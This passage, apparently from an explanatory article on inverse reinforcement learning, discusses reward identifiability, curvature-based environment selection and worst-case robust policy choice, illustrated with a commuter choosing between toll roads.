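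The algorithm of Villin and colleagues also uses curvature to choose the dynamics. For rewards that are linear in features, the curvature of the optimal return shows how strongly the policy responds to a change in each direction of the weights. Where the curvature is zero, demonstrations in that environment cannot reveal the weight, however many there are. By requesting the environment that could still reveal the most, the algorithm learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. The main theory assumes an optimal expert whose level of randomness the learner knows. If this assumption is wrong, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimum, and more data from the same expert do not remove it.

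*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns how behaviour relates to reward from examples in which the reward is known, then applies what it learned to new behaviour. This avoids choosing a human model by hand. The labelled examples take the place of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

### Acting well without the right reward

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a false reward does no harm in imitation if it helps the learner copy the behaviour, but understanding a person's preferences requires the true reward.

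Estimating return from behaviour is also much more stable than inferring reward from behaviour. If the reward is linear in features and the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1, then two policies whose averages differ by at most $t$ on every feature have returns that differ by at most $t$. For example, if the intended drive averages 30 minutes and the learner's averages 31, the learner loses the value of one minute, however much the commuter values it. So a set that contains the intended behaviour can support a useful guarantee in the environment where the demonstrations took place, even when the reward is unknown.

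*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that a learner in a new environment choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the behaviour. Suppose the commuter intends to take A every morning under the original tolls, which fits any value of time of at least 40 cents a minute. If the toll on A then rises to $5, staying on A costs the commuter at most $1 more than the best road, whatever their value of time. If the user also knows that the value is at most a dollar a minute, taking A on five mornings in six and B on the sixth reduces the worst-case average loss to 83 cents. The learner that settled on 40 cents risked a loss of $5 after the same toll rise.

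Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. The same data can be informative for one task and useless for another. Here the data are good enough for choosing a road after the toll rise, but the commuter's value of time could still be anywhere between 40 cents and a dollar.

The approach fails if the new environment depends on something the demonstrations never tested. Suppose a new road D has a sea view, unlike the old roads. We can't tell from the commuter's loyalty to A how much they would enjoy the view, so without a limit on its value, both taking D and avoiding it could lead to an arbitrarily large loss. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* gives an example in which the worst case is infinite for every policy, so it can't be used to choose between them. Limiting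 the size of the rewards makes the worst case finite, but the choice of road may then depend on the limit. Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback when the worst-case loss is too large, or else accepting a weaker guarantee. Asking the commuter about the view would help more than recording more drives on A.
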